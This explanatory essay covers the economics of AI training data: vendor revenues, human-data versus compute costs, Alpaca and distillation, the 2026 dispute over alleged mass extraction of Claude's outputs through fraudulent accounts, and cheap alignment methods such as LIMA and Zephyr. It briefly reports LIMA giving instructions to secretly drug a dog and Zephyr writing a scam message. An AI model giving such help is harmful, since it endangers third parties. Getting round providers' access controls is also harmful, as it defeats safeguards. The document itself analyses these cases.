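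Scale AI shows that a vendor can lose ground in a growing market. Bloomberg reported that the company had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. Meta then bought 49 per cent of it for $14.3 billion, and OpenAI and Google reportedly ended their contracts (Jackson, 2025, *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*). Mint's *Scale AI layoffs* reports that in 2026 the company cut dozens more jobs in the team that serves the big laboratories, and that Forbes projected revenue just above $1 billion for the year. Some of that revenue isn't for data, since Scale AI (2026) counts building AI applications for companies and governments as one of its two core businesses.

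Handshake's data business had a run rate of about $550 million in January 2026 and close to $1 billion by April, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI가 일자리 뺏는다더니…의사·변호사 몸값 더 뛰었다, 왜?*, which relays The Information. In late August Lord still spoke of about $1 billion, of which 60 to 70 per cent goes to experts and about $300 million stays with the company. He may have meant revenue earned rather than run rate, or growth may have paused. A smaller rival, Micro1, grew from $100 million to $500 million in eight months. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, says Micro1 keeps 60 to 70 per cent, but the net figure it gives, $150 million to $200 million, implies that Micro1 pays out that share and keeps the rest.

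| Vendor | Latest figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---:|---|
| Mercor | $3.0 billion | Gross run rate, October 2026 (estimate) |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion | Revenue, 2025 |
| Scale AI | over $1 billion | Projected revenue, 2026, applications included |
| Handshake | about $1 billion | Gross, August 2026, data business only |
| Micro1 | $500 million | Gross run rate, August 2026 |
| Innodata | $90 million | Revenue, first quarter of 2026 |
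| Ooak | over $100 million | Run rate, December 2026 |

Innodata's figure is the only one here from a publicly traded company's published results, as reported in International Business Times' *Innodata (INOD) Stock Surges 25% on Massive AI Data Wins*. Multiplying it by four and adding up the column gives a little over $7 billion a year. That sum is only a rough estimate of the market's size because it combines different dates and kinds of figures and leaves out the smaller vendors.

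### What OpenAI expected to spend

One reported forecast of a laboratory's spending on data comes from OpenAI. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says that OpenAI expected to pay $500 million for training data "this year", tapering to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. The article treats the documents as new and gives OpenAI's estimated 2025 revenue as $4 billion. That figure is close to OpenAI's 2024 revenue of about $3.7 billion and far below its actual 2025 revenue, which was $13.1 billion according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. The forecast therefore almost certainly dates from 2024, so "this year" means 2024.

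OpenAI's spending on human data now looks unlikely to fall to $200 million, as forecast. Mercor, which has OpenAI among its top customers, grew from an estimated run rate of $35 million at the end of 2024 to $3 billion less than two years later. Lu cites a 2025 Time magazine investigation that put each major laboratory's spending on human data at roughly $1 billion a year. That figure may be somewhat high, since Surge AI and Mercor together took in less than $1.8 billion in 2025. Five laboratories spending $1 billion each would have had to spend most of it with other vendors or on their own annotators. Still, if OpenAI spent anywhere near $1 billion, its bill had doubled within a year of the forecast that it would shrink.

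The $500 million also covers "training data" in general, which could include licences for news archives or books, so it is best treated as an upper limit on what OpenAI paid people to write, compare and grade.

### Is data more expensive than computing?

Zhu and Kang compared the costs of human data and computing for 2024 in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. For data, they added up the estimated revenue of the major vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. For computing, they used the total reported cost of the final training runs of top models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. By this measure, the data cost 3.1 times as much as the computing.

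The ratio is believable under its own assumptions. Scale AI's $870 million, Surge AI's $1–1.2 billion and Mercor's $35 million at most add up to about $2 billion. Dividing that by 3.1 gives $600–700 million for computing, or more than $100 million for each of the six models. That is a substantial amount, given that the full training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour.

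The two sums cover different things. The vendors' revenue includes data for every model their customers were working on, including failed experiments, tests and models that were never released. It also includes spending by Google, a large customer, although none of the six models is Google's. The computing sum covers only one final run per model and, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge, leaves out the cost of building data centres and of the research before the run.

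Zhu and Kang report that data costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. The data figure needs even more caution, because if total vendor revenue had grown that much, the 2023 market would have been worth about $23 million, and Meta's spending on 1.4 million labels for Llama 2 could have accounted for all of it. They attribute the increase largely to Mercor, which had hardly any revenue in 2023, and don't expect such growth to continue.

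Figures for a single company allow a fairer comparison. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, analysed OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024. It used press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September of that year, around the time of the data forecast. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference (running its models for users), $3 billion on training and $2 billion on research, so training and research together came to $5 billion. Epoch AI reached the research figure by assuming that OpenAI spreads research computing over two years in its accounts. The documents included projections for the last quarter, and Epoch AI warns against treating them as completely reliable.

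To see how much of the $5 billion produced a released model, Epoch AI estimated ranges for the final runs. For GPT-4.5 the inputs were 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of each range (the geometric mean, which suits ranges this wide) gives

$$63{,}000 \times 122 \times 24 \times \$2.12 \approx \$390 \text{ million}$$

The other models, from GPT-4o to the video generator Sora Turbo, add roughly $70 million by the same method, if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 calculations a second. If every estimate were at its high end, the total would be about $1.9 billion, less than 40 per cent of the $5 billion. Most of OpenAI's research and training budget went to experiments, preparatory runs and models it had not released.

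Dividing the $500 million data forecast by each of these amounts gives very different answers.

| OpenAI's computing in 2024 | Cost | Data cost as a multiple |
|---|---:|---:|
| Final run of GPT-4o alone | $14–69 million | 7–36 |
| Final runs of all released models, middle estimates | $460 million | 1.1 |
| All research and training | $5 billion | 0.1 |
| All computing, including service to users | $6.8 billion | 0.07 |

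Across the table's rows, the cost of data ranges from a tenth of the cost of computing to 36 times as much, even though OpenAI's actual spending on each is the same. The last two rows are more reliable than the first two because they compare a year's spending on data with a year's spending on computing. In those rows, data would still cost less than computing even with a large error in the data figure. If OpenAI had bought everything that Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor sold in 2024, it would have spent about $2 billion on data, less than half of what it spent on research and training computing.

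The gap has probably not closed since. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, according to The Decoder, more than four times the rough total for all the vendors in the table above. Some researchers think spending on data could one day match spending on computing, according to Inc. Russia. Spending on human data would have to grow much faster than spending on computing for years to get there, and laboratories are also increasing the computing they use for post-training. According to Huxiu's account of Lord's interview, the top teams already use about as much computing for post-training as for the main pretraining run.

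Zhu and Kang's ratio is more useful to a group that can skip the experiments and repeat a finished recipe. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, training took $360 of computing, and they estimate the cost of the 600 training examples at $60,000, or 167 times as much. For MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, they compare $500,000 of computing with $14 million for 140,000 examples. Both data figures are replacement costs rather than recorded payments, and they assume that people produce each example by hand for $100. A team that can get its examples from another model pays much less. But $100 is low for expert work. If the vendor keeps a third, the remaining $67 buys about 47 minutes from someone who earns $85 an hour, and the lease task would surely take longer.

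### Why laboratories pay

Much of the demand comes from tasks that can't be checked automatically, and the evidence for this is good. Vendors' customers want tasks in law, medicine and finance, where a rubric is often the only practical way to turn a judgement into a reward. They also want variety. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States alone, each with workflows on which nobody has yet tested the models, and adds that companies do the same job by different rules. Covering other languages multiplies the work further, and ZDNet Korea reports fast-growing demand for expert data in Korean from finance, law, manufacturing and the public sector. Laboratories will need to buy data for fewer occupations if skills learned in one carry over well to others, but nobody knows how far they do.

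Laboratories competing for business customers can easily justify the expense. OpenAI expects revenue from these customers to grow from $2 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2030, according to The Decoder, so a few million dollars for better accounting tasks is small by comparison. Laboratories also seem to care about who else has the data. Micro1 can sell some of its datasets to several customers at a gross margin of 80 to 90 per cent, Inc. Russia reports, and critics complain that such sales help Chinese developers catch up. A ready-made dataset can help a laboratory keep up with its rivals but is unlikely to put it ahead, which gives it a reason to pay more for custom work. The departures from Scale AI after Meta bought its stake also suggest that laboratories care about who can see their data, although OpenAI denied that it was worried about trade secrets.

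The evidence on legal and reputational risk is more indirect. Laboratories pay people to judge harmful material. According to bianet, Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included psychological harm to workers who had to evaluate disturbing content. A company whose model produces such content in public presumably risks more than that, but no laboratory has published how much of its data budget it spends to avoid the risk. Buying data also creates risks. After Mercor had a security breach in March 2026, Meta suspended its work with the company.

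Vendors increasingly sell evaluation data alongside training data. A laboratory that trains a model on lease reviews needs lease reviews that were not in the training data to test whether the model has improved. The lawyer's rubric can be used for both training and evaluation. Mercor runs public benchmarks called APEX and also sells training data for the skills they measure. According to Sacra, a model trained on nearly 2,000 of Mercor's cases came first in the corporate-law part of one benchmark, completing 26.6 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt. This is evidence that a fairly small set of expert cases can help, but weaker evidence that the model improved at legal work in general, because Mercor produced both the training cases and the benchmark.

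### How much of this is alignment?

Most of the tasks that vendors describe teach professional skills. If alignment means making a model do what its users intend, nearly all of this spending counts as alignment spending, because a user who asks for a lease review wants it done well. The share is probably small if alignment means making a model honest, safe and unwilling to help with serious harm, since vendors often mention accountants, engineers and bankers in their product descriptions but write little about refusals or deception.

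Outsiders cannot split the spending exactly, partly because the two come in the same purchase. Four of the five criteria in the lease rubric concern competence and one concerns honesty, but the laboratory pays the lawyer a single fee for all five. Dividing that fee by criteria or by points would be arbitrary, since the honesty criterion took a minute to write and depends on everything else in the task. Similarly, an environment such as a simulated office can test both whether a model finishes the accounts and whether it reads emails it was told to leave alone, and most of the cost is in building the office.

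Vendors' financial records don't separate safety work from other work either. Mercor's documents show revenue by type of customer, so the 91 per cent from laboratories would include orders for both safety tests and banking tasks. The closest published figure is from 2023, when Meta reported that a tenth of the training samples for Llama 2 were for safety. That figure doesn't measure spending, and Llama 2 was a chatbot that did not operate other people's software.

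Only the laboratories could supply the rest, and they have become more secretive. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on what they disclose, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release. IBM scored 95, so companies can choose to disclose far more than the average, though IBM has less to lose by openness than those competing to build the strongest models.

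## Stanford's Alpaca: training on the outputs of a proprietary model

The laboratories that pay lawyers and programmers to write training tasks also sell access to the finished models. A customer who trains another model on these models' answers gets some of what the laboratory paid for, but pays only for the queries. In March 2023, eight researchers at Stanford University, five of them students, showed how little this could cost.

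### A $600 assistant

Academics at the time had no open model that behaved like OpenAI's best ones. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built one on a university budget and described it in *Alpaca*. They started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project, Self-Instruct. They gave these as examples to text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI charged customers by use to access through its API (an interface that lets their software send prompts), and had it write more. It produced 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500, or under a cent each.

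The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta's first Llama family, on this dataset with supervised learning. The run took three hours on eight GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours, and cost less than $100.

The claim that Alpaca performed about as well as its teacher, text-davinci-003, rests on a small test. The five students compared the two models' answers to everyday requests, such as writing an email, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. With only 179 comparisons, the true preference for Alpaca could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 58 per cent, and five members of one research group are a narrow panel. Taori and colleagues acknowledged the test's limits and noted that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with its teacher. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania instead of Dodoma.

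For $600, Stanford made a model that behaved like an assistant in most conversations, but the team said from the start that it had not designed adequate safety measures for general use. Stanford put a demo online with a content filter from OpenAI and a watermark in the model's text, then later took it down, citing the hosting costs and the inadequacy of the filters.

### What the $600 leaves out

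The announced total covers OpenAI's fee and what Taori and colleagues call their "initial run". It doesn't include other training runs or labour. If each of the five students worked on Alpaca for one month at an assumed monthly wage of $4,000, their labour cost $20,000, more than thirty times that total.

The borrowed inputs were worth far more. Meta had paid to pretrain LLaMA and let researchers use it free for non-commercial work. OpenAI had paid for its own pretraining and, as with InstructGPT, for the human feedback that made text-davinci-003 follow instructions. Having people write 52,000 answers at $10 each, the price assumed in the hypothetical project above, would have cost $520,000, about a thousand times what Stanford paid OpenAI.

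The $600 figure still holds as the approximate cost of making a free base model respond in the manner of an assistant when someone else has already trained an assistant to copy.

### What imitation copies and what it misses

Other groups soon built similar models, and the makers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested that idea.

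*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* describes training base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens. The main dataset consisted of ChatGPT conversations that were already public: about 50,000 from ShareGPT (a site where users posted them), 27,000 answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. This data was free, and the researchers didn't have to query OpenAI's model to get it. They also made a narrow dataset by having ChatGPT generate 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ten examples. These resembled Natural Questions, a standard test of facts found in Wikipedia.

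About 70 paid raters compared the imitators with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged around 70 per cent of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. Automatic tests gave a very different picture. On exam questions, programming and factual knowledge, the models trained on general conversations did no better than the untuned base models and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, the percentages of correct answers were:

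| Base model | Before imitation | After general conversations | After targeted questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the 6,000 targeted examples closed almost two thirds of the gap for the larger model, while a far bigger general dataset widened it. Some of this may be due to answer format, since the test accepts only exact matches with a short expected answer and the conversations had trained the models to write at length.

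The raters had been responding largely to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13 per cent of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81 per cent. A second answer from ChatGPT used one 83 per cent of the time. Nearly all the imitators' answers also had an authoritative tone. One answer compared two learning algorithms in ChatGPT's usual format, with an introduction and a list of differences, but was wrong throughout. Raters without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors, and the same effect may partly explain Alpaca's 90–89 result.

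Gudibande and colleagues think the gap exists because a model gets its knowledge from pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it to bring that knowledge out. A small set of a stronger model's answers can't supply what the base model never learned. Training on those answers may even teach the weaker model to guess, because it is rewarded for stating facts it hasn't learned.

The results are better for alignment than the paper's title suggests. As the imitation data grew, the models produced less toxic text and learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did. OpenAI had worked to make ChatGPT cautious, and the imitation models learned that caution from conversations that users had posted for fun. The study measured only toxicity, so it doesn't show whether the copied caution would survive a determined attempt to get round it. The paper concludes that a group with an equally good base model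 can easily copy a rival's persona and behaviour without paying for annotation.

### Distilling reasoning

The 2023 study trained weak base models, mostly on ordinary conversations. Later developers trained better base models on step-by-step solutions to difficult problems. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the scores of several Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, after training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA consists of hard science questions.

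| Model | Parameters in use per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A student model the size of Alpaca came within five points of its teacher on MATH. According to Epoch AI, distillation let these models reach a given MATH score with at least a hundred times less pretraining compute, and a given GPQA score with several times less. Imitation, which previously left reasoning scores unchanged, can therefore now raise them. The training required around 4 billion tokens of data, which is still modest but is 27 times the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used.

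Their other findings have held up better. Training on targeted data already worked in 2023, and the new successes are also in targeted skills. The smaller student models lose much more on GPQA than on MATH, which fits the idea that knowledge is harder to transfer than a method of working. Epoch AI suspects that distilled models do better on popular tests than in general use, and notes that OpenAI's "mini" models are often weak at recalling facts.

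Copying a model takes more than collecting its answers. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that data from a particular teacher sometimes makes a student unexpectedly worse. Finding a teacher that helps takes experiments, which belong under development runs. Lambert adds that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Those attempts account for most of the computing, and another model's answers can't replace them.

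### What the contracts allow

Stanford restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models. OpenAI's Services Agreement still generally bars customers from doing so, with some exceptions, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, reports that Anthropic similarly forbids training competing systems without its permission. Lambert describes bans on distilling API models, including Google's, for competitive purposes as long-standing.

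What counts as competing is much less clear. A university model that nobody sells may not compete, but a company can download it and build a product on it. There can also be many steps between the proprietary model and a later one. Lambert gives the example of a developer who uses a GPT model to create data for a small program that converts PDFs to text, runs the program over millions of documents, and trains a new language model on the result. Nobody has settled whether that last model is distilled from GPT.

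In practice, researchers mostly train on proprietary models' outputs despite the terms. Lambert recalls that academics and open developers worried a lot about the terms in 2022 and 2023, but that the worry faded during 2024 because no company had acted against a small developer. Ai2 distilled its Olmo models from a mix of open and closed models, and also used stronger models' outputs for Tülu 3. NVIDIA trained its recent Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models, which developers can run without an API account. Large companies also distill competitors' models. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

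A breach of contract is also not the same as theft. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) finds most of the legal options against distillation in the United States weak. Copyright protects a company's code, but distillation doesn't copy that code, and text that a model wrote without enough human authorship isn't protected. A trade secret has to be secret, and anyone with an account can obtain a model's ordinary answers. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, breaking a website's terms generally doesn't violate the federal computer-fraud law, though using false identities to get back in after a company has cut off access might.

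In July 2026, Sokhansanj made one important exception, for distillers who could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning. He thought the trade-secret argument would be different in that case, but saw no evidence that any distillers had obtained it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since alleged that some did.

### The dispute of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, a model Anthropic doesn't sell in China. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic based this on network addresses, account data and similar activity seen by other companies, and said it had traced some accounts to individual researchers. Most of the exchanges concerned coding and the use of tools.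 Anthropic said DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade answers against rubrics, which would give it some of the benefit of expert marking without hiring experts.

The accusations grew over the year. In a June letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba had run the largest such campaign it knew of, which CyberScoop puts at 28.8 million interactions in six weeks. By October Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers. It attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Some of these were allegedly customer requests that the Chinese companies passed on to Claude, so the totals don't measure training data.

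OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September, saying it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It said the campaign involved more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. Three weeks earlier, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA had named six companies and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports.

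Anthropic and OpenAI can see their own logs but haven't published them, and both gain if the government restrains their competitors. The Reuters review is more independent. It covered over 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Many openly describe training on American models' answers. One university team, for example, used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a Qwen model. These documents show that the practice is common, but not that anyone used fraudulent accounts.

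The evidence is weaker for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build it. Outside evidence included an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group. He found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. A model could also learn to do this from Claude's text on the public web. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who objected that the claim lacked evidence.

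Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. In talks with American officials in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime later appeared on Anthropic's list.

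It is unclear how much the copying helped. Lambert estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges in the February report came to 150–400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. But at the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange he assumed, those would come to 1.5–3.8 billion tokens, and about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. The later figure for DeepSeek is also eighty times as large. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. Nobody has published an experiment that could show which view is right.

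In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert accepts that companies should stop people from extracting information the companies meant to hide, but he objects to the term "distillation attack". He would call the conduct jailbreaking or abuse, because distillation is a routine method that academics and small companies depend on. He fears that if lawmakers come to associate the method with crime, they may write rules that make it risky to use Chinese open-weight models, for which American researchers have no immediate substitute. Lambert has a stake in this, since his own institute distils, but Anthropic also describes distillation as legitimate and widely used, so the dispute is over access and purpose, which the term obscures.

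### Who pays if everyone can copy

The economic case for copying is that once a company has paid to make a model helpful and careful, another group can reproduce much of that behaviour for a few hundred dollars without making the original any worse. Society then gets more well-behaved models for the same spending on annotation. The best evidence for this is that models trained to imitate ChatGPT learned its refusals.

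Anthropic argues the opposite, warning that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the original. A student model could keep or lose them, because it learns whatever its data contains. General conversations include refusals, whereas a dataset of successful coding sessions contains hardly any. Outsiders could test whether the recent Chinese models have kept the safeguards, and Sokhansanj proposes that a US government institute do so.

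The argument against copying is that it discourages laboratories from paying for new data. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory could buy expert data for accounting tasks for $60 million, and the better model would bring in an extra $10 million a month until rivals caught up. If rivals need a year, the laboratory earns $120 million and makes a profit of $60 million. If copying lets them catch up in four months, it earns $40 million and loses $20 million. A laboratory that expects this won't buy the data, so rivals won't have the better model to copy.

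This problem should affect professional skills more than safety. A company that trains its model not to help with weapons lowers its own legal and reputational risk, and it keeps that benefit even if a rival copies the refusals. The incentive to invest in professional skills has clearly not collapsed either, since the laboratories' spending on expert data grew rapidly while distillation was common, though it might otherwise have grown faster. Sokhansanj replies to the charge of free-riding that the laboratories themselves built on open-source software, published research and other people's writing. This is a good reply about fairness, but it doesn't change the calculation in the example.

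Laboratories can also protect their investment by restricting what outsiders can see and use, but these restrictions also hinder small projects. Early academic research had built on Gemini's full reasoning, but Google stopped showing it to users, probably because it feared distillation. Distillers had also exploited educational accounts and security research programmes, so Anthropic has tightened its checks on both.

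Copying can change who leads only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Published methods mostly help both sides equally and leave that ratio unchanged, because large laboratories also read the literature and can hire the people who wrote it. Distillation gives more help to the developer that is behind, because it has a stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses, on evidence it calls patchy, that this makes the poorer developer's computing several times more effective. A fourfold gain would reduce a tenfold disadvantage to 2.5-fold.

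A university group with a thousandth of a frontier laboratory's computing would still be behind by a factor of 250 after the same gain, so it has little reason to try to catch up. The savings are much larger for a single skill, as the MATH scores showed. A group that wants to study one behaviour, or teach it to an open model, can often get the examples it needs for less than Stanford paid in 2023.

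## Replacing human labels: from LIMA to an equal-budget experiment

Stanford trained Alpaca without paying people to write examples, but also without preference training, for which Meta bought 1.4 million human comparisons. Other researchers have tried to avoid buying most human examples and comparisons by choosing a few very good examples or having a language model do the labelling. Their early results on chat tests were surprisingly good, but didn't show whether a team with a fixed budget should spend it on human or model labels.

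### Three early projects

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how few examples a model needs. The team, mostly at Meta, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference training. It took 750 examples from public websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and 50 from an academic collection, and wrote the other 200 itself. Crowdworkers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They rated its answer at least as good as that of text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF, 65 per cent of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4's 43 per cent of the time. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

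LIMA concluded that a model learns almost everything in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, training on up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not improve the responses, while filtering the examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. But crowdworkers' preferences are a weak test of anything beyond style, as models trained to imitate ChatGPT had shown.

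Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples showed the model how to handle a harmful request, whereas Meta used about 100,000 safety samples for Llama 2. LIMA answered 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but with so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 90 per cent. Of the ten prompts with malicious intent, it answered only six safely. When one user wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog without anyone noticing, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave instructions.

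In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, added preference training without buying human labels. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI feedback. UltraFeedback's makers gave each of 64,000 prompts to four models from a pool of 17, and GPT-4 graded all 255,864 answers on four criteria, including truthfulness and helpfulness, according to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025). For each prompt, the Zephyr team paired the answer that had the highest average grade with one of the other three, picked at random.

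A training run took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or $64–128 at $2 per GPU-hour. On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34 and Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter assistant scored 6.86. In a shorter trial, SFT alone scored 6.64. Adding DPO on the comparisons raised the score to 7.00, while adding more SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers instead lowered it to 6.19.

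GPT-4 had graded both the training data and the test, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to favour long answers and models distilled from it. Better evidence for the labels comes from *UltraFeedback* (2023), which trained a reward model on the data and reported that it predicted people's choices well on four human-labelled datasets. Zephyr was much weaker than proprietary models at mathematics and coding. Tunstall and colleagues did not address safety, and when a user requested a scam text message, Zephyr wrote one and added a disclaimer that it was for educational purposes.

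Both LIMA and Zephyr relied on somebody else's finished answers or grades. *ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) had a base model produce most of its own training data. The team, also at Meta, gave 5,000 example answers from a public dataset to Llama 3 8B and used 4,000 human ratings to train it to act as a judge. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 200 answers to each of 50,000 new prompts, and the judge picked the best for further training. Meta had also used weekly human labels to judge the current model's answers, but ALMA's new judgements required only computing.

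ALMA's pipeline used 512 H100 GPUs for about five days, or 61,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $123,000 at $2 an hour. That is far more than a student project could pay, but very little compared with the human annotation it was meant to replace. ALMA used 9,000 labels, less than 1 per cent of the number Meta used for its own assistant, Llama 3 8B Instruct, which implies that Meta used more than 900,000. At $5 each, those would cost over $4.5 million.

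ALMA scored 8.22 on average across five chat tests graded by GPT-4o, and Meta's assistant scored 8.25. But the 5,000 public example answers had already raised the base model's score from 4.00 to 7.94, closing 93 per cent of the gap to Meta's assistant before the ten rounds began. Since those examples alone nearly match the company's full post-training on these tests, the results can't show much about what the rest of its labels added. Yasunaga and colleagues found that their judge was right 87 per cent of the time when tested on recognising safe answers, but they left the safety of the finished model to future work.

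### Matching the dollars

These projects used different base models, tests and data, so comparing their scores can't show which kind of label is better value. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), from the Georgia Institute of Technology, compared the two kinds on equal budgets. The researchers trained each of three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5) to be a helpful assistant and, separately, to summarise Reddit posts.

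The human data came from existing public datasets. Those for helpfulness were NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which is drawn from Reddit. The summaries came from OpenAI's TL;DR dataset.

They generated the synthetic data themselves. For each helpfulness pair, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 used a random persona to write a short conversation with two alternative final answers. Qwen3-32B then compared the two answers 32 times in shuffled order, and the majority vote became the label. In one conversation, a user asked why a film crew might not use every type of lighting. Qwen3-32B chose a one-sentence answer over a longer one that ended with an irrelevant clause about everyone having needs.

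Each model went through SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO on the pairs. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers that people had preferred. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won. The researchers repeated every run with a second random selection of data and got the same pattern.

The price of a human pair is an estimate. Anthropic had once reported paying crowdworkers at least $60,000 for a dataset of roughly 39,000 to 45,000 conversations, which gives $1.30–1.55 each, and Banerjee and colleagues used the lower figure. For synthetic data they counted tokens and applied a hosting company's public prices. Generating the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56 and judging them cost $1,052.67, so

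$$\frac{\$15.56 + \$1{,}052.67}{105{,}128 \text{ pairs}} = \$0.0102 \text{ per pair}$$

The same calculation gives $0.0194 for a summarization pair, nearly all of it for the 32 votes. With a single vote, a helpfulness pair would cost about $0.0005, and the labels might not be much worse, since votes agreed with the majority 92 per cent of the time on average.

These prices buy very different amounts of data.

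| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summarization pairs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | 1,275,000 | 670,000 |

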